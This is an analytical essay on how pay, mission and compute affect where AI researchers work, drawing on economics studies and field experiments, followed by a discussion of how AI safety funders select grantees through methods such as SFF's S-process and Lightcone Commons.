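In a 2004 study, Scott Stern compared the job offers each scientist received and found that employers who allowed their scientists to publish offered lower pay.

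Comparing offers made to the same person matters because stronger scientists tend to get offers that are better in every respect. Suppose a strong scientist has two offers, one for $150,000 with freedom to publish and one for $170,000 without it, and a weaker scientist has a single offer of $110,000 without it. The job with freedom to publish pays $150,000, while the two without it average $140,000, so that freedom seems to come with higher pay. But the stronger scientist, who is the only one with a choice, would have to give up $20,000 to get it. A simple comparison of salaries can therefore hide the trade that Stern was looking for.

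If employers can pay less when they let scientists publish, some scientists must value publishing enough to accept less money. This is evidence that pay matters but isn't the only thing that decides where scientists work, since employers who restrict publication apparently have to pay more. However, employers that allow publication may also offer better colleagues or more interesting projects, which could explain part of the pay difference. The offers also don't show how many scientists would choose differently if the gap were larger. And Stern's study predates the modern market for AI researchers, in which the highest-paying employers may also have the best equipment.

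Scientists also differ in how much they care about such things. Jurowetzki and colleagues cite 2010 work by Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann on scientists' "taste for science". The idea is that people with less of this taste, or more interest in money, tend to choose industry. If so, the academics who have already left were probably the easiest to tempt, and another pay rise of the same size would attract fewer of those who remain. Roach and Sauermann studied scientists with PhDs in general, so we can't tell from their work how strong this sorting is among AI researchers.

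### Meta's $100 million offers

The closest thing to a test of whether pay decides where AI researchers work came in June 2025, when the press reported that Meta was offering $100 million signing bonuses to researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These researchers already worked at frontier companies, so they had less compute and prestige to gain from moving than a professor would, and Meta could mainly offer them more money.

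*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that at least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. We don't know how many received offers. Seven acceptances would suggest that pay is very powerful if only ten people received offers, but that most people at this level want something else if a hundred did. The size of the offers is also uncertain. Epoch AI calls the $100 million packages alleged, and Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* mentions offers to Anthropic staff worth tens of millions. A $100 million package spread over four years would be $25 million a year, which is below Epoch AI's estimate for a star.

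Most of the evidence that people refused Meta's offers comes from the chief executives who were trying to keep them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that many of his employees had turned Meta down, and that some wouldn't even speak to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. He also refused to raise anyone's pay in response, because Anthropic assigns each employee to a level and doesn't negotiate. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that none of his company's best people had accepted. Both men had an interest in making refusal look normal, and Altman could decide who counted as one of the best after seeing who had left.

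Burleigh also reports that Anthropic still employed 80 per cent of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Most of the Meta employees in this group must have joined before the $100 million offers, so Meta's low figure is weak evidence about whether the people who accepted those offers stay.

Some Anthropic employees may also have turned down Meta's money because they expected to make more by staying. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion at the time, and its value passed $2 trillion, about 32 times as much, when its shares began trading in November 2026. An employee with shares worth a little over $3 million in the summer of 2025 would have had about $100 million by then, or somewhat less after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025,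 and we don't know what the people who refused owned.

### Amodei's worry

A year later, Amodei seemed less sure of his staff's motives. In August 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026) reported that he worried people were joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons. The report relied on one person familiar with internal discussions, and Anthropic had not commented publicly, according to Eastern Eye.

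Many people found Anthropic's worry about people joining for the pay funny. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* quotes a joke about a local man discovering economics. It also quotes the engineer Gergely Orosz, who made the more serious point that Anthropic shouldn't be surprised people come for the pay when it reportedly pays more than any other AI company.

Amodei's reported worry carries some weight because it is awkward for a company that presents itself as driven by its mission, and because he knows more about Anthropic's recruits than an outsider does. But it is only his impression, and nobody has published figures on how many recruits chose Anthropic for the money. The worry is also compatible with what he said in 2025, because the company may have begun to attract different people. Someone who joined when Anthropic was small took a bigger risk for a less certain reward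 than someone who joined shortly before its listing.

Anthropic still competes on grounds other than pay. In December, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted new employees to tell the companies they had rejected why they chose Anthropic. By then the listing had made hundreds of its people millionaires, which makes their other motives even harder to judge.

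### People who left the money behind

Well-paid researchers often don't stay long. The Next Web reported that Meta spent heavily on its superintelligence team and then lost several prized recruits to OpenAI. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she co-founded, in the summer of 2026 and joined OpenAI days later. She was the fourth co-founder to leave in a year. In June, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

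The Next Web attributes such moves partly to compute, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to work in one's own way. That is plausible, but The Next Web doesn't give the terms of the new jobs, so a researcher who moves may be getting more interesting work, more money or both. Some also wanted to own shares before a stock-market listing, which is a financial reason to leave even a very well-paid job. These cases suggest that a high salary isn't enough to keep a researcher when another rich company wants to hire them.

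Some academics have decided against a company job. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as companies draw professors and students away from universities. They acknowledge that people inside the companies use models months ahead of anything the public has, and that friends and colleagues of theirs have already left university posts. Their choice shows that at least some people with good prospects will put other considerations first, but not how many, because those who join a company have less reason to write an essay about it.

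The clearest case of someone giving up money is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and his shares would have vested after six, according to Mills (2026), *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Other researchers had resigned over safety before, but presumably after enough years to keep their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could probably afford the loss more easily than most people.

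In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported Coxon's reasons for resigning. Coxon thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race. Two senior colleagues who were still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with part of this. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development, so many more employees shared Coxon's fears than resigned over them.

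Those who stay may do so for the pay or because they think they can make AI safer from inside, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Coxon's resignation shows that conviction can outweigh a large sum for one person, but his colleagues' reaction suggests that people with similar beliefs can make opposite choices.

### Junior engineers, senior researchers and stars

None of these studies followed junior engineers choosing between a company and a safety nonprofit, but some things are reasonably clear.

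Even the lower company salaries exceed a postdoc's $50,000 by enough to decide whether someone can pay off a loan or support a family, so pay probably matters a good deal in choosing where to work. Academics also tended to move to industry early in their careers, though these moves may reflect training and access to equipment as well as money. Many juniors have no company offer, so a nonprofit's salary matters to them mainly if it is too low to live on.

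Senior researchers have more choice, and the evidence on them is better but mixed. Stern's comparison suggests that scientists will accept somewhat less pay for the freedom to publish. Zellers's account suggests that a higher salary may not be enough if the job lacks the resources needed for the research. A nonprofit can test whether compute or pay matters more to candidates by offering some more compute and others more pay. It may also be able to share a senior researcher with another employer, as the companies did with a third of the professors who joined them.

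Several companies can pay top AI developers millions, so pay often doesn't distinguish one offer from another. Meta showed that a big enough difference can still persuade some of them to move, but a safety nonprofit is unlikely to outbid these companies. It would have to find people who, like Coxon, are willing to give up the money, and offer them work they can't do at a company.

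## Setting salaries outside the large AI companies

A nonprofit, university or public institute that wants to hire AI researchers can match company pay, cover part of the difference, or keep salaries low and rely on people who care about the work. Few can match company pay, since at Epoch AI's figure of about $1 million each, 40 researchers would cost $40 million a year. Offering higher salaries should attract more applicants, but some of them may want only the money. It also adds to the cost of existing staff, who usually expect the same raise.

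### Staff who share the employer's aims

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organisations that exist for a mission instead of profit, such as public agencies and private nonprofits. A worker who shares the mission gets some satisfaction when the work succeeds, so the employer can offer less money for the same effort.

In a simplified version of their model, a worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the project's chance of success. A success is worth π to the employer. It brings the worker a bonus b, plus satisfaction worth θ if the worker shares the employer's aims. Effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2.

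- The worker chooses the e that maximises e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ.
- The employer keeps π − b from each success, so it chooses the b that maximises (π − b)(b + θ), which is b = (π − θ)/2.

Suppose a success is worth $800,000 to the employer, and amounts in the model are in millions of dollars. If the worker doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0), the best bonus is $400,000 and the project has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the worker values success at $400,000 (θ = 0.4), the best bonus falls to $200,000 and the chance of success rises to 60 per cent.

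Research groups rarely pay bonuses like this, but similar reasoning applies to salaries. A person will take a job if the salary, plus whatever the mission is worth to them, beats their best alternative. Someone with a $250,000 offer who would give up $60,000 a year to work on safety will accept a safety job at $200,000.

Hiring for shared aims has a drawback that Besley and Ghatak call entrenched conservatism. A safety group that hires only people who already believe in its research agenda may save on salaries, but it will have fewer people willing to say if the agenda isn't working.

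The usual worry about high pay, that it attracts people who don't care about safety, follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a nonprofit raises its salary from $200,000 to $260,000. An engineer who doesn't care about safety and could earn $220,000 elsewhere would reject the old salary but accept the new one. So would a stronger engineer who could earn $400,000 elsewhere but would give up $150,000 of it to work on safety. The nonprofit gains from the raise only if it hires the second engineer.

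### Field experiments in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) used the recruitment drive to test how pay affects who applies. Of the 106 recruitment sites, 65 chosen at random announced a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500), and the other 41 announced 3,750 pesos.

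Applicants sat a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and motivation for public service. Those at the higher-wage sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, and they scored higher on both reasoning and motivation for public service. The higher salary seems to have attracted people who were both more able and more committed.

The motivation scores came from applicants' own answers, and job applicants have a reason to sound public-spirited. This would explain the result only if applicants exaggerated more when the salary was higher, which is possible because they had more to gain. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Their results cover who applied and who accepted, but not who did the job better.

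*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) did measure performance, in a Zambian experiment that varied the advertised career prospects instead of the salary. The government was recruiting health workers for remote villages in 48 districts. In half of the districts, its posters invited people to boost their careers and listed nursing among the jobs they could move up to. In the other half, the posters asked whether people wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned pay. Everyone hired got the same information about promotion and trained together for a year, so any later difference in performance should reflect who had applied.

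The career poster drew applicants who were more able on average but cared less about helping others. However, the most able applicants cared about this equally whichever poster had drawn them, and the selection panels mostly hired them. The recruits from districts with the career poster were therefore more able than the other recruits and cared just as much about helping others. They made 29 per cent more household visits, and the share of underweight young children in their areas was 25 per cent lower.

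Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to what able people can earn elsewhere. Someone with good alternatives is unlikely to apply for a village health job unless they care about the work. An employer that picks the best applicants therefore gets motivated people too, while one that picks at random from applicants attracted by career prospects may not.

The results from Uganda were less encouraging. In *Essays in Development Economics*, Deserranno (2015) studied how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited workers to make health visits and sell goods such as soap and cooking oil. BRAC paid no salary, so the workers lived on their sales, and their earnings varied widely. Deserranno could therefore truthfully advertise the same job with different earnings in 315 communities, choosing at random whether each community saw the highest, average or lowest earnings of existing workers.

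In a separate survey, people who heard the highest figure were 17 per cent more likely to think that workers did the job for money rather than to improve health. The high figure attracted more applicants overall, but people who had volunteered in health care were 36 per cent less likely to apply when they heard it than when they heard the low one. When Deserranno asked recruits to donate privately to a health charity, those from the high-pay communities gave 55 per cent less.

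The high-pay recruits were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some may have left because they earned less than the advertisement had led them to expect, regardless of how motivated they were. But the gap shrank by 40 per cent and was no longer statistically significant once Deserranno accounted for how prosocial the recruits were. Prosocial workers also performed better in the first year. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019), the published version, reaches the same main conclusion.

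### Why the Ugandan result was different

Deserranno argues that pay affects how people see a job mainly when they don't know it well. BRAC had never worked in these villages, and the job was part health work and part sales. Applicants had to guess which part mattered more, and high earnings made sales seem more important. The Mexican job was also new, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The Mexican agents had nothing to sell, so a higher salary gave people less reason to think the job was about money.

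The more attractive offer brought in abler people in Mexico and Zambia. In Uganda, the recruits' education and income were similar at every advertised pay level, perhaps because the candidates differed little in either. BRAC therefore lost some motivated applicants without getting more educated ones. It favoured candidates who cared about the community, but it couldn't hire people who had been put off applying.

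### From village health work to AI research

The Mexican raise moved the job from about the 65th to the 80th percentile of local wages. A safety nonprofit could give the same percentage raise and still pay far less than a company. Anyone who turns down a company job to take $260,000 at a nonprofit is giving up a lot of money, so the nonprofit doesn't need to worry much that they came for the pay.

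That reasoning doesn't apply to people without a company offer. For a recent graduate choosing between the nonprofit and a $50,000 postdoc, $260,000 may be the highest salary available. Higher pay is therefore more likely to draw people who only want the money into junior jobs than into senior ones, although it may also attract juniors who care about safety and couldn't live on less.

The Zambian result also depended on the panels' ability to recognise talent. Ashraf told the American Economic Association that a small difference in talent can make a huge difference in results, and the same may be true of research. But it is hard to identify a good researcher without seeing several years of their work. An employer that can't pick out the best applicants will hire people closer to the average applicant, and in Zambia the average applicant was less prosocial when the poster stressed careers.

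A new safety group may be as unfamiliar to candidates as BRAC was to Ugandan villagers. If its advertisement leads with the salary and describes the research vaguely, candidates may mistake the group for another AI startup. The group can reduce this risk by saying what problem it works on, who can use its results and whether it sells anything to AI companies. An established group whose papers candidates have read can advertise a high salary with less risk of being misunderstood.

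None of the three experiments involved researchers, so these are reasoned guesses. A funder with dozens of grantees could run a version of the Mexican experiment by randomly choosing which of them advertise a higher salary. It could then compare what other offers the recruits turned down and how many were still there two years later. A single nonprofit makes too few hires to learn much this way.

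### What a raise costs

Suppose a nonprofit employs 40 people at $200,000 each, so its annual salary bill is $8 million. It wants to hire five more people, who will come only for $260,000. If it raises everyone's salary to match, its bill for 45 people will be $11.7 million. That is an increase of $3.7 million, or $740,000 for each new hire.

Only $1.3 million of the increase goes to the new staff. The other $2.4 million pays for raises of $60,000 each for 40 existing staff, so the cost depends heavily on who gets the raise.

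| Who gets $260,000 | Increase in the salary bill | Cost per extra hire |
|---|---|---|
| The five new hires only | $1.3m | $260,000 |
| The new hires and ten existing staff who do the same kind of work | $1.9m | $380,000 |
| Everyone | $3.7m | $740,000 |

These figures assume that the existing staff would have stayed anyway. If five of them would have left without the raise, the nonprofit would have had 35 people and a bill of $7 million. Spending $11.7 million then gives it ten more people, at an extra $470,000 each. An employer should therefore find out who is likely to leave before calling a general raise wasteful.

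The cost also depends on how many people the higher salary attracts. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that the number of people the Mexican government could recruit rose by about 2.15 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in pay. If people responded about as strongly to the nonprofit's 30 per cent raise, it would bring in about 25 people instead of five, at about $356,000 each. But the estimate is for a single employer, and some of the nonprofit's extra hires may come from other safety groups.

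A funder that supports several of these groups should consider whether they are competing for staff with companies or with each other. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for the best people. This makes sense if it helps them hire from companies or keep staff who would otherwise leave for one. But if one grantee hires from another, Coefficient pays more for a researcher it was already funding.

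### Salaries that employers advertise

Resolution, the alignment group that Coefficient funds, says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms", but it doesn't try to match the shares that frontier companies offer. The statement gives no salary figures, so candidates can't tell from it how much less they would earn than at a frontier company.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, was advertising two engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 in autumn 2026, according to Manifund. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000. The two ranges overlap, although "staff" is a senior grade, so the jobs may not be equivalent. A well-funded nonprofit can evidently come close to a company on base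 salary, but it has no shares to offer, and at Anthropic these may be worth far more than the salary.

Survival and Flourishing Corp's product manager job pays $100,000 to $150,000, less than half as much as its engineering jobs. An employer can defend a gap that reflects what different occupations earn elsewhere more easily than one that comes from paying a newer employee more than an existing one for the same job.

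Public institutes have less freedom to set salaries because their pay has to fit a government system. An institute such as the UK AI Security Institute could still add an allowance to the base salary for technical posts, which would let it pay engineers more without raising everyone else's pay. Nonprofit evaluators, which test companies' models, may need separate pay scales too. They hire engineers whose skills the companies also want, while their policy and operations staff get fewer offers at the salaries companies pay engineers.

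### Offering something other than a higher salary

Some researchers would rather have more compute than more pay. In the example above, the $2.4 million spent on raises for existing staff could instead buy about $53,000 of compute a year for each of the 45 people. Resolution offers its researchers AI models for theoretical work and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. It also promises many strong colleagues. An employer can ask candidates what experiments they would run with a bigger compute budget. Those without a good answer probably won't accept compute in place of salary.

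A nonprofit can give researchers the right to publish at very little cost. If scientists accept lower pay for that right, as Stern's comparison of job offers suggests, a nonprofit that promises it has an advantage over a company that restricts what its researchers can release. To use this advantage, the nonprofit should put the promise in the contract and name any exceptions, such as findings that would help someone build a weapon. If most of a job's work falls under the exceptions, the nonprofit will need another way to attract researchers.

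A time-limited post lets an employer pay more without committing to a permanent increase. Five people on two-year contracts at $260,000 a year would cost $2.6 million, and existing staff may find a temporary difference in pay easier to accept. The employer should be honest about whether it expects to renew the contracts, since people who feel misled about a job may leave early, as some of BRAC's recruits may have done. A fixed term will suit someone on leave from a university better than someone who would have to give up unvested company shares to take the job.

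Location can also help attract candidates. In Mexico, candidates were much less likely to accept a job far from home. Survival and Flourishing Corp lets its staff work remotely and asks them to meet in the San Francisco Bay Area for only two to four weeks a year. Remote work is worth a lot to someone who would otherwise have to move to one of the world's most expensive cities.

### Asking candidates about the share price

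Employers that pay well can also try to find out what motivates candidates. Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, according to Mills. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Interviewers choose from suggested questions, which may explain the difference.

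The question is about a real conflict between the company's stated mission and its employees' wealth. It may identify candidates who have never thought about that conflict or who openly put the money first. But candidates can guess which answer the company wants and give it without giving anything up. Some also pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

The value of the question depends on how many people can fake the answer. Suppose 60 of every 100 candidates would put safety ahead of their shares, and 54 of those 60 give a good answer. If only eight of the other 40 also give one, 87 per cent of those who pass have the right motive. If coaching raises that number from eight to 28, the proportion falls to 66 per cent, only slightly above the 60 per cent expected without the question.

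It may also exclude honest people. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that the interviewer didn't seem to like it when they admitted they wouldn't be happy if the shares went to zero. Most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune, including many who would support the decision that caused the loss. An interviewer would learn more by asking what the candidate would do about the decision than how they would feel.

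Past behaviour is harder to fake. In Uganda, recruits who had volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit, and those who donated more of their own money also tended to stay longer. An AI safety employer can ask whether a candidate has turned down better-paid work or spent months on a safety project that did little for their career. It should also consider what the candidate could afford, because a short record of sacrifice may reflect a lack of money more than weak commitment. Someone with savings can work unpaid for six months more easily than someone supporting a family.

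## Choosing whom to fund and on what terms

Like employers, funders know less about applicants' work than the applicants do, and applicants have an incentive to make it sound good. A funder also can't easily take back a grant that turns out badly. It has to decide how thoroughly to check applicants before paying them, and how much money to hold back until it sees what they do with the rest. Checking takes time from grantmakers, who are scarce, and from applicants, who could be doing research instead.

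### Four ways to find grantees

Most of the money in AI safety goes through programme officers, who study a field, approach promising people and recommend grants for them. The process can be quick even for very large sums. Coefficient confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Salaries are the main cost. The main risk is that the members of a small team with similar views will all overlook the same things.

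Strangers also struggle to get a programme officer's attention. The five funders that expect to give the most in 2026 account for about 89 per cent of the money on Manifund's list, and Manifund marks none of them as taking general applications. Coefficient does run calls on a few topics and invites founders to get in touch. The OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for safety funding, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals.

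In an open call, anyone can apply and reviewers pick the best. Applicants do most of the work. If each of the 581 applicants to grantmaking.ai spent ten hours on an application and valued their time at $50 an hour, together they spent about $290,000 worth of time competing for $1 million. At two hours each, the total would be about $58,000, so a shorter form can save the field a lot of time.

Regranting avoids most of this, because one person with a budget can say yes after a conversation. The Falcon Fund, which the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads on Manifund, aims to decide within a week and had made five grants worth $140,000 by late September 2026. Because nobody else has to agree, unusual projects have a better chance of being funded, but so do weak projects by the regrantor's friends.

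A funder can also have several outsiders assess the same applications, then use a formula to combine their opinions into a set of grants. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with giving through a foundation, where the donor sets a direction and defers to the staff on details. With several evaluators, the donor sees how each would spend different budgets and backs the most convincing, and so delegates less power.

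| Method | Speed | Main cost | Likely error | Openness to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme officers | 12 days to several months | Staff salaries | A small team misses what it doesn't know | Low without an introduction |
| Open call with review | Five days at BlueDot, over five months at Schmidt Sciences | Applicants' and reviewers' time | Arbitrary choices among good applications | High, though few may win |
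| Regranting | Days to weeks | Little per grant | One person's blind spots and friendships | Depends on whom the regrantors know |
| Pooled evaluators | Two to eight months | Evaluators' time and fees | Hurried reading and misuse of the formula | High if one evaluator takes an interest |

### How well reviewers' scores predict results

The best-known evidence on reviewers' judgement comes from a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that reviewers had scored one standard deviation worse produced about 7 per cent fewer publications and 15 per cent fewer citations, even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicant's previous record and institution. The reviewers seem to have noticed something about the proposals that a CV wouldn't show.

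Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed these grants in 2016. They kept only those with scores in the top 20 per cent, since a funder with little money has to choose among applications of about that quality. Within this group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive.

Both findings can be true. Suppose grants with better scores earn 15 per cent more citations on average, but individual grants vary by much more than that. A reviewer comparing two strong applications would then be only slightly better than a coin toss at picking the one that earns more citations. Neither study could show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Citations are also a rough measure, because they depend on a topic's popularity as well as the quality of the work.

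This suggests that a safety funder's reviewers should spend their time removing weak applications and little time ranking strong ones. grantmaking.ai screened out 143 applications. It also chose 33 projects from the 91 that reviewers endorsed, and this is where the NIH evidence gives least reason to trust a ranking. The fund could have drawn lots among the 91, which would have saved time and left a fair comparison group for anyone later testing the grants' effect.

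Unlike NIH applications, many AI safety applications come from beginners with no record to assess, which probably makes good ones harder to recognise. But the applications may also vary more in quality, which would make the worst ones easier to reject.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The S-process ("Simulation Process") is the best-documented way of pooling evaluators' judgments in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) describes it roughly as follows.

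1. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. This is the applicant's marginal value, and it usually falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. Software simulates the evaluators taking turns to give away money. On each turn, an evaluator's next slice goes to the applicant where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.
3. The evaluators discuss the results, voting on which topics to discuss first. They revise their estimates and the software runs again, until the last meeting.
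4. The funders make similar estimates for the evaluators, stating how much they value each additional dollar that an evaluator directs.
5. The funders look at the resulting grants and can make final adjustments.

Suppose two evaluators, Maria and Tom, each have $300,000 to divide among three applicants in $100,000 slices. The table shows how much each of them values an applicant's first, second and third slice. A slice's value depends on how much the applicant has already received from both evaluators, so if Maria gives A its first slice, Tom has to consider whether A needs a second.

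| Applicant | Maria's values | Tom's values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 3 | 6, 4, 1 |
| B | 7, 5, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

Maria goes first and gives $100,000 to A, which she values at 10. Tom gives his first slice to C, at 9. Maria then compares A's second slice, at 8, with B's first, at 7, and chooses A again. Tom gives C a second slice. Maria now gives a slice to B, because a third slice for A is worth only 3 to her, and Tom gives his last slice to C. A ends up with $200,000, B with $100,000 and C with $300,000.

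C gets the most money although Maria thinks it is worthless. If the two evaluators had averaged their values and funded the six best slices, each applicant would have received $200,000. If every grant had needed both evaluators' approval, C would have received nothing. SFF intends this result and says the process favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone likes.

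Discussion can change the result. If Maria convinces Tom that C couldn't use a third $100,000, his last slice goes to B instead. The funder can also change the result by letting the evaluator it trusts more allocate more of the money. If Maria allocates $400,000 and Tom $200,000, Maria's extra slice goes to B and C loses its third slice.

Evaluators can differ widely in how much they recommend for the same applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had three groups of evaluators in its 2025 round, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. A low figure doesn't always mean a low opinion,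 because an evaluator may add nothing once others have funded an applicant. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was also a Main Track evaluator that year. In such a small field, evaluators will often have ties to the applicants.

SFF slightly limits the power of single enthusiasts by adding a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's values. Its recommendations made up $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total in 2025.

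An evaluator could cheat by pretending not to value a popular applicant, so that the other evaluators fund it instead. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who has been an SFF evaluator four times, says that evaluators can't do much of this without it being obvious, and that SFF shuts out those who try.

### SFF's 2026 round

SFF's 2026 main round recommended 115 grants worth $63.13 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range. The Freedom Track, whose evaluators were meant to look especially for ways to avoid concentrations of power, accounted for almost half the money. Its evaluators recommended $31.22 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million, according to Manifund. The Main Track's $13.49 million was within its range. The Fairness Track recommended $8.02 million, about twice the top of its range, and the simulated evaluator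 added $10.40 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it predicts. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $20 million for the main 2024 round against an estimate of $5 million to $15 million, and $21 million for the first round of 2023 against an estimate of $10 million. The extra money helps applicants but makes the evaluators' job harder. When a round doubles in size, many of the additional dollars depend on values that evaluators may have estimated carelessly because they didn't expect the money to go that far.

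In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 evaluators described a mistake by a colleague, whose initial values implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. After the two discussed it, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. The evaluator thought that most such mistakes were harder to spot, and estimated that SFF's grants probably achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

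Evaluators also had little time. SFF told them to expect about 30 hours of work, which would give the 12 evaluators 360 hours in total, or one hour for every $175,000 they directed. The critic said the required work took much longer than 30 hours, and mentioned an instruction to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the closer reading. Even then, 30 hours would allow at most 36 minutes per application. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He thought the criticisms were valid but still viewed SFF positively overall.

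Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) waited just over five months, from the deadline on 22 April to the announcement on 30 September. Some got money sooner through Speculation Grants, which SFF's regrantors can approve outside the main round. The regrantors approved over $8 million of these in April and May. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the main round, and applications without one were rarely evaluated in the past. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says that over 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.

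Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, acknowledged in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also said his organisation had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators recommended. It doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The organisation's earlier messages had wrongly suggested that the panel could veto grants, but it could only advise.

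A funder can reasonably refuse to pay for something it thinks is harmful. But the S-process relies on one enthusiastic evaluator being enough to get a project funded, and a late filter on controversial grants is most likely to remove the projects that only one evaluator likes. SFF could have saved time for applicants who had no chance, and for the evaluators who studied them, by publishing the filter before applications opened.

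### What Lightcone Commons changed

Habryka, whose team helped build SFF's software, launched a competing platform in July and described it in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). The platform uses much the same process as SFF, but its application has only four required questions, and evaluators can ignore projects outside their field. Funders can join or leave until a round ends, and no funder or evaluator can block another's grant.

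When funders like the same project, they split the amount they are all willing to give in proportion to their budgets. Without this rule, each might wait for the others to pay. Suppose one funder with $2 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The second funder therefore pays about $83,000 of the project's $150,000, despite having the smaller budget.

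Evaluators on the platform earn 2 per cent of the money they direct. If the first round distributes about $45 million as expected, all of it through the 15 confirmed evaluators at the full fee, they will earn an average of $60,000 each. This pays for more careful work than SFF's 30 hours allow. But evaluators earn nothing for advising funders to keep their money, and persuasive evaluators may earn more than accurate ones. Funders can watch the evaluators debate and switch evaluators in the next round, which should help if the funders can tell good grants from bad ones by then.

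Invited regrantors can pay urgent projects immediately. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, $10,000 of the award repays the regrantor and the project gets the other $40,000. Regrantors can therefore reuse their money when the evaluators support their choices, but will run out if they only back projects that nobody else wants to fund.

The platform was due to announce its first recommendations around 23 October, but by 1 November it had published no results or list of grantees, according to Manifund. The round appeared to be decided, since Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, said that day that funders had agreed to give it $275,000. It is too early to say whether the grants are better than SFF's. The platform hopes to run a round every month, which would be a clear improvement on five months if it succeeds.

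### Project money, general support and length

A project grant pays for one piece of work, while an organisation can spend general support on anything it does. Nearly all of SFF's 2025 grants were for general support. General support suits a team whose judgement the funder trusts, because the team can move money without asking when research plans change. A project grant suits a funder that wants to support one laboratory in a large university but not the rest of it.

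Project grants often pay too little of an organisation's running costs. The Foresight Institute, which funds safety work among other science, capped overhead at 10 per cent in its 2026 call. A project might cost $80,000 in salaries and equipment, and the group might need another $20,000 for overhead such as rent, accounting and management. If the cap applies to the $80,000, the grant covers only $8,000 of that overhead, and the group has to find the other $12,000 elsewhere. A group that wins many such grants can grow and still run short of money.

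Restricting a grant to a named project gives the funder less control than it seems to. If the group would have done the project anyway, the grant frees the group's own money for other work and is in effect general support.

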